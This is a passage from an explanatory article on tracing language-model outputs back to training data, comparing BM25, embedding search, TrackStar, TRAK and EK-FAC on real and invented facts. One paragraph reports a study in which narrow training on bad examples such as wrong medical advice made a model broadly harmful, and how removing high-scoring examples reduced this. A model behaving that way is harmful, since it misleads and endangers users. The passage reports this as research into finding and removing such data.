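1. Split the training data into about 11 billion chunks by joining sentences until a chunk has about 150 tokens for web text, or 256 for mathematics and code.
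2. Run a separate text-embedding model on each chunk, and store the resulting vector of 1,024 numbers in compressed form.
3. Split Steerling's output into chunks, run each one through Steerling, and average the vectors of its tokens. This gives one vector of 4,096 numbers per chunk.
4. Convert that vector into 1,024 numbers with a small trained network, so that it is comparable with the stored vectors.
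5. Return the stored chunks that have the highest cosine similarity to it.

Averaging token vectors discards information about which tokens mattered. Two tokens with the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) have the average (2, 2), and so do two tokens that both have the vector (2, 2). In a chunk of 150 tokens, a single name has only a small effect on the average, even if it determined what the model wrote next.

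The conversion in step 4 further weakens the link with Steerling. Madsen and colleagues trained the small network to reproduce the vector that the text-embedding model gives for the same chunk. If it did this perfectly, the search would return the same list as the text-embedding model alone, whichever language model had written the words. Steerling's own representation can therefore affect the result only through errors in the conversion.

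Madsen and colleagues state that the scores do not come from the model's own computation, and they call the search "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". Another of Steerling's explanations does come from that computation. Before it predicts a token, the model splits its representation into a sum of parts, many of which stand for named concepts, so each concept's contribution to a token's score is an exact term in a sum, like the contributions of the stored contexts in a nearest-neighbour language model. The paper's illustration shows the concepts and the retrieved training chunks side by side, and a user could easily assume that both explain the prediction equally faithfully.

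The only reported test of the search used 1,000 stored chunks as queries and checked whether the compressed index returned the same chunk among the top ten, which it did 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression loses little, but the test did not measure whether people find the retrieved chunks relevant or whether the chunks had any effect on the output.

### Estimating influence from gradients

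Gradient methods estimate how training on a document changes the probability of the output. As with classifiers, they do this by taking the dot product of two gradients. This is difficult at scale because the model may have billions of weights and the training set hundreds of millions of documents.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, made this workable for a model with eight billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training data, a collection of web text called C4. Their method, TrackStar, treats the output and every passage in the same way:

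1. Compute the gradient of the loss, and divide each entry by its typical size during training.
2. Shorten the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection.
3. Reduce the directions in which gradients vary most, including those that all the test questions share because they have the same wording.
4. Scale the vector to length 1, and rank the passages by dot product.

The third and fourth steps correct for hubs, which in this case are passages that mimic the form of the question or that are long and have large gradients. Even with the shortened vectors, the index takes up 87 terabytes.

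### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the model

Chang and colleagues tested the model on 5,415 facts, with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They separately measured whether a retrieved passage states the fact and whether it affects the model. To measure the effect, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten passages.

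They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a general text-embedding model. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first passage that states the fact, so it is 1 if that passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For the search through C4, the results were:

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
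|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 is best at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages change the model about two and a half times as much as BM25's. In another search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose. So retrieving the wrong sentences does not fully explain the weak effect of BM25's results.

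Of the methods here, Gecko is the most similar to Steerling's search, since both compare vectors from a text-embedding model. Gecko found relevant passages easily, but those passages changed the model less than the ones BM25 or TrackStar found. Sun and colleagues likewise found that, on two of their three datasets, a general text-embedding model barely predicted the effects of retraining. Steerling's search may do better or worse, but without a similar test there is no reason to treat its top chunks as influential.

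The extra training step is an imperfect measure of cause because it shows what a passage would add to the finished model, which may differ from what the passage did during training. If the model learned a fact from a sentence early on, another step on that sentence would add little, so the sentence may score low because the model has already learned from it. The step is also close to what gradient methods estimate, which should favour them, although one of them, the plain dot product, still did poorly.

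The retrieved passages are more informative than the averages. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model guesses from associations between names and nationalities. For a question about the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country, the top passage was about an orchestra in Amsterdam. When the model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is English, one of the top passages was a web page containing repeated notices that an entry was only available in English and other languages.

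If the name did prompt the answer about Addis Ababa, the passage about the professor is more informative than a correct obituary would be, because the user can tell from it that the answer was a guess. Most readers would still find these passages absurd as explanations. Other odd passages are probably just noise. For example, the model correctly named the city where Cadillac was founded, but TrackStar's top result was a description of a podcast about video games and comics.

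The passages TrackStar identified as influential stated the fact more often when the model was larger or had trained for longer. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on text that contains the fact. Even for their largest model, though, there was still a clear gap between the passages that influenced the output and those that stated the fact.

### Invented facts with known sources

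Nobody knows which training documents a language model learned a real fact from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by training a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents about them. In one task, each fact concerns an invented function that always returns the same invented value. In the other, a rule sends objects to a queue called Cedar or one called Birch according to a single property, such as whether a suitcase has a red strap.

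They varied the number of documents per fact, N, from 1 to 50, with different wording in each document. The question about a fact used a form that appeared in none of its documents. They then counted what share of a fact's N documents appeared among the N highest-ranked ones. For 50 invented functions, with random ranking at 0.02, the shares were:

| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
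|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

TRAK and EK-FAC are both influence methods. TRAK uses a random projection to reduce the gradients to fewer dimensions and corrects for how they overlap, while EK-FAC approximates the curvature matrix one layer at a time. Both got worse as more documents stated the same fact, but comparing the two versions of TRAK shows that much of its sharp decline came from reducing the gradients to too few dimensions.

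Adding documents per fact also reduced how often each one was repeated in training. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so each document appeared 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. Some of the decline may therefore come from the weaker effect of each document rather than from redundancy itself.

Representation similarity, computed here between the final-layer vectors at the last token of the question and of the document, was weak throughout. It fell to 0.00 when Yu and colleagues added distractors, which are single lines that copy the form of a question and give the same value, but for a different function. The last-token vector evidently reflects the form of a text more than the fact in it. Steerling averages over all the tokens and converts the result, so this failure does not carry over directly, but it shows that a search in a model's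 own representations can fail badly.

The distractors reduced TRAK's score to almost zero at every N and kept EK-FAC's below 0.2, while BM25 still scored at least 0.89. On the routing rules, BM25 again scored 1.00, and no gradient method scored above 0.32.

The design of the tasks contributes a lot to BM25's success. Each function has a unique name, which appears in the question and in every document about that function, but not in the distractors. Each routing rule likewise has its own property words. Searching for the rarest word in the question is therefore enough to find the right documents. BM25 would do much worse if the documents described a function without naming it, or if many irrelevant documents used the name.

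Invented facts also remove the distinction Chang and colleagues found between documents that state a fact and documents that cause a model to produce it. Only the documents about an invented fact could have taught it to the model, so finding those documents is the same as finding the cause. BM25 finds them by matching words, and it would return the same list for a model that had never trained on any of them. Yu and colleagues accept that the field needs tests in which shared words are a less reliable way to find the right documents.

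### Two repairs to the influence scores

Yu and colleagues traced the failures of the gradient methods by scoring each token of a document separately. The usual loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. They replaced this with the negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)), because the two gradients differ by a single factor:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss.

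After training, the model predicts the value of a function with high confidence wherever a document states it. The usual score multiplies each word's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that word. A function value with a p of 0.99 gets a factor of 0.01, while an incidental word with a p of 0.2 gets a factor of 0.8, which is 80 times as much weight. The better the model has learned a fact, the less weight the usual score gives the words that state it. The log-odds loss removes this factor.

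Yu and colleagues also correct for document length by averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document. A document about a function has about 250 tokens, and only a few of them state the value. If three tokens score 10 each and the rest score 0, the average over 240 tokens is 0.125. A 12-token distractor with one token scoring 3 and the rest 0 averages 0.25, so it ranks higher. Averaging only the top ten scores gives 3.0 for the real source and 0.3 for the distractor.

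With distractors and 50 documents per fact, the plain gradient dot product found 1% of the sources. The top-ten average alone raised this to 30%, the log-odds loss alone raised it to 35%, and using both raised it to 100%. With both changes, EK-FAC also found nearly all the sources of the invented functions. On the routing rules, its average score rose only from 0.19 to 0.55, perhaps because more of a document's words matter there. TrackStar still scored only 0.13 with distractors.

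A better test is whether the repairs help find documents that affect a model's accuracy on real facts. Yu and colleagues took an existing collection of such facts, removed the highest-ranked training documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell, averaged over eight runs. At the largest number of removals, the log-odds loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both repairs together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The top-ten average made little difference, changing the drop by at most six points in either direction. In ordinary use, nobody knows the true sources, so a developer has no direct way to choose how many tokens to count.

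The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Ranking 5,000 documents with EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores took about 39 hours on one graphics processor, while BM25 took a few seconds without one.

### Deleting and rewriting high-scoring examples

The removal test worked on facts, each of which probably had few sources. General behaviour is harder to trace to particular examples. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, then retrained four open models with one to seven billion parameters. They kept the training data in the same order, so reshuffling could not explain any differences.

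The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked far better. The models declined to respond more often when the new answers declined, and less often when the new answers attempted a response. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

The ranking therefore identified good examples to rewrite. This does not show that the original answers caused the behaviour, because rewriting them teaches the model something new. One selected example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which resembles the unanswerable questions in the test. A new answer to it may carry over to those questions.

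Removing examples had clearer effects in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), which concerns a model that behaves badly in general after training on narrow bad examples, such as wrong medical advice. Half of each training set was harmless and half was bad. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples produced a model that was substantially less "evil", as rated by another language model.

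Kowal and colleagues argue that influence scores for a single output tend to be highest for examples that share its surface wording. They therefore scored the examples against a direction in the model's representations that stands for the bad behaviour as a whole. The fastest version, which takes the dot product of this direction with each example's representation, was 20 times as fast as influence functions and did about as well in many settings. A search by representation can thus find examples that matter when the query is a general behaviour and the user removes a whole group of examples. But half of the data was bad by design, so a filter that recognised bad advice without using the model might also have worked.

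Deleting whole documents is an imprecise way to remove a behaviour that has sources throughout the data. Matlin and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a small model. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents cut it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising only about 2% of the tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. As with the invented facts, the effect was concentrated in a few words, which scoring whole documents had obscured.

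### What a user may conclude from a match

Each kind of match supports a different claim, and a display should say which one it is making:

| Kind of match | What a user may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The training data contain this wording. | Whether the model copied it, and whether it is true |
| High BM25 score | The document uses many of the same distinctive words. | Whether it states the same fact, and whether the model learned from it |
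| Similar representation | The document is similar by the stated measure, often in subject. | Whether it had any effect on the output |
| High influence score | More training on the document would probably make the output more likely. | Whether it caused the output in the first place, and whether the output is correct |
| Change after removal and retraining | Models trained without these documents behave differently. | Which document in the group mattered |

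A long exact match of rare words makes copying likely, especially if only one document contains it. A response without a match may still be unoriginal, because changing a single word can break an exact match. With representation similarity, it also matters which model produced the vectors, since a search like Steerling's might return much the same chunks for any model that had written the same text.

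Someone checking an answer can best start with word matching or a text-embedding search, then open the document and judge it as a source. Influence scores are more useful to a developer who wants to know why a model gave a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 facts that their model got wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that stated the model's answer, and many of these answers were correct alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key said comedian. Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or the answer, which suggests that the model had often been guessing.
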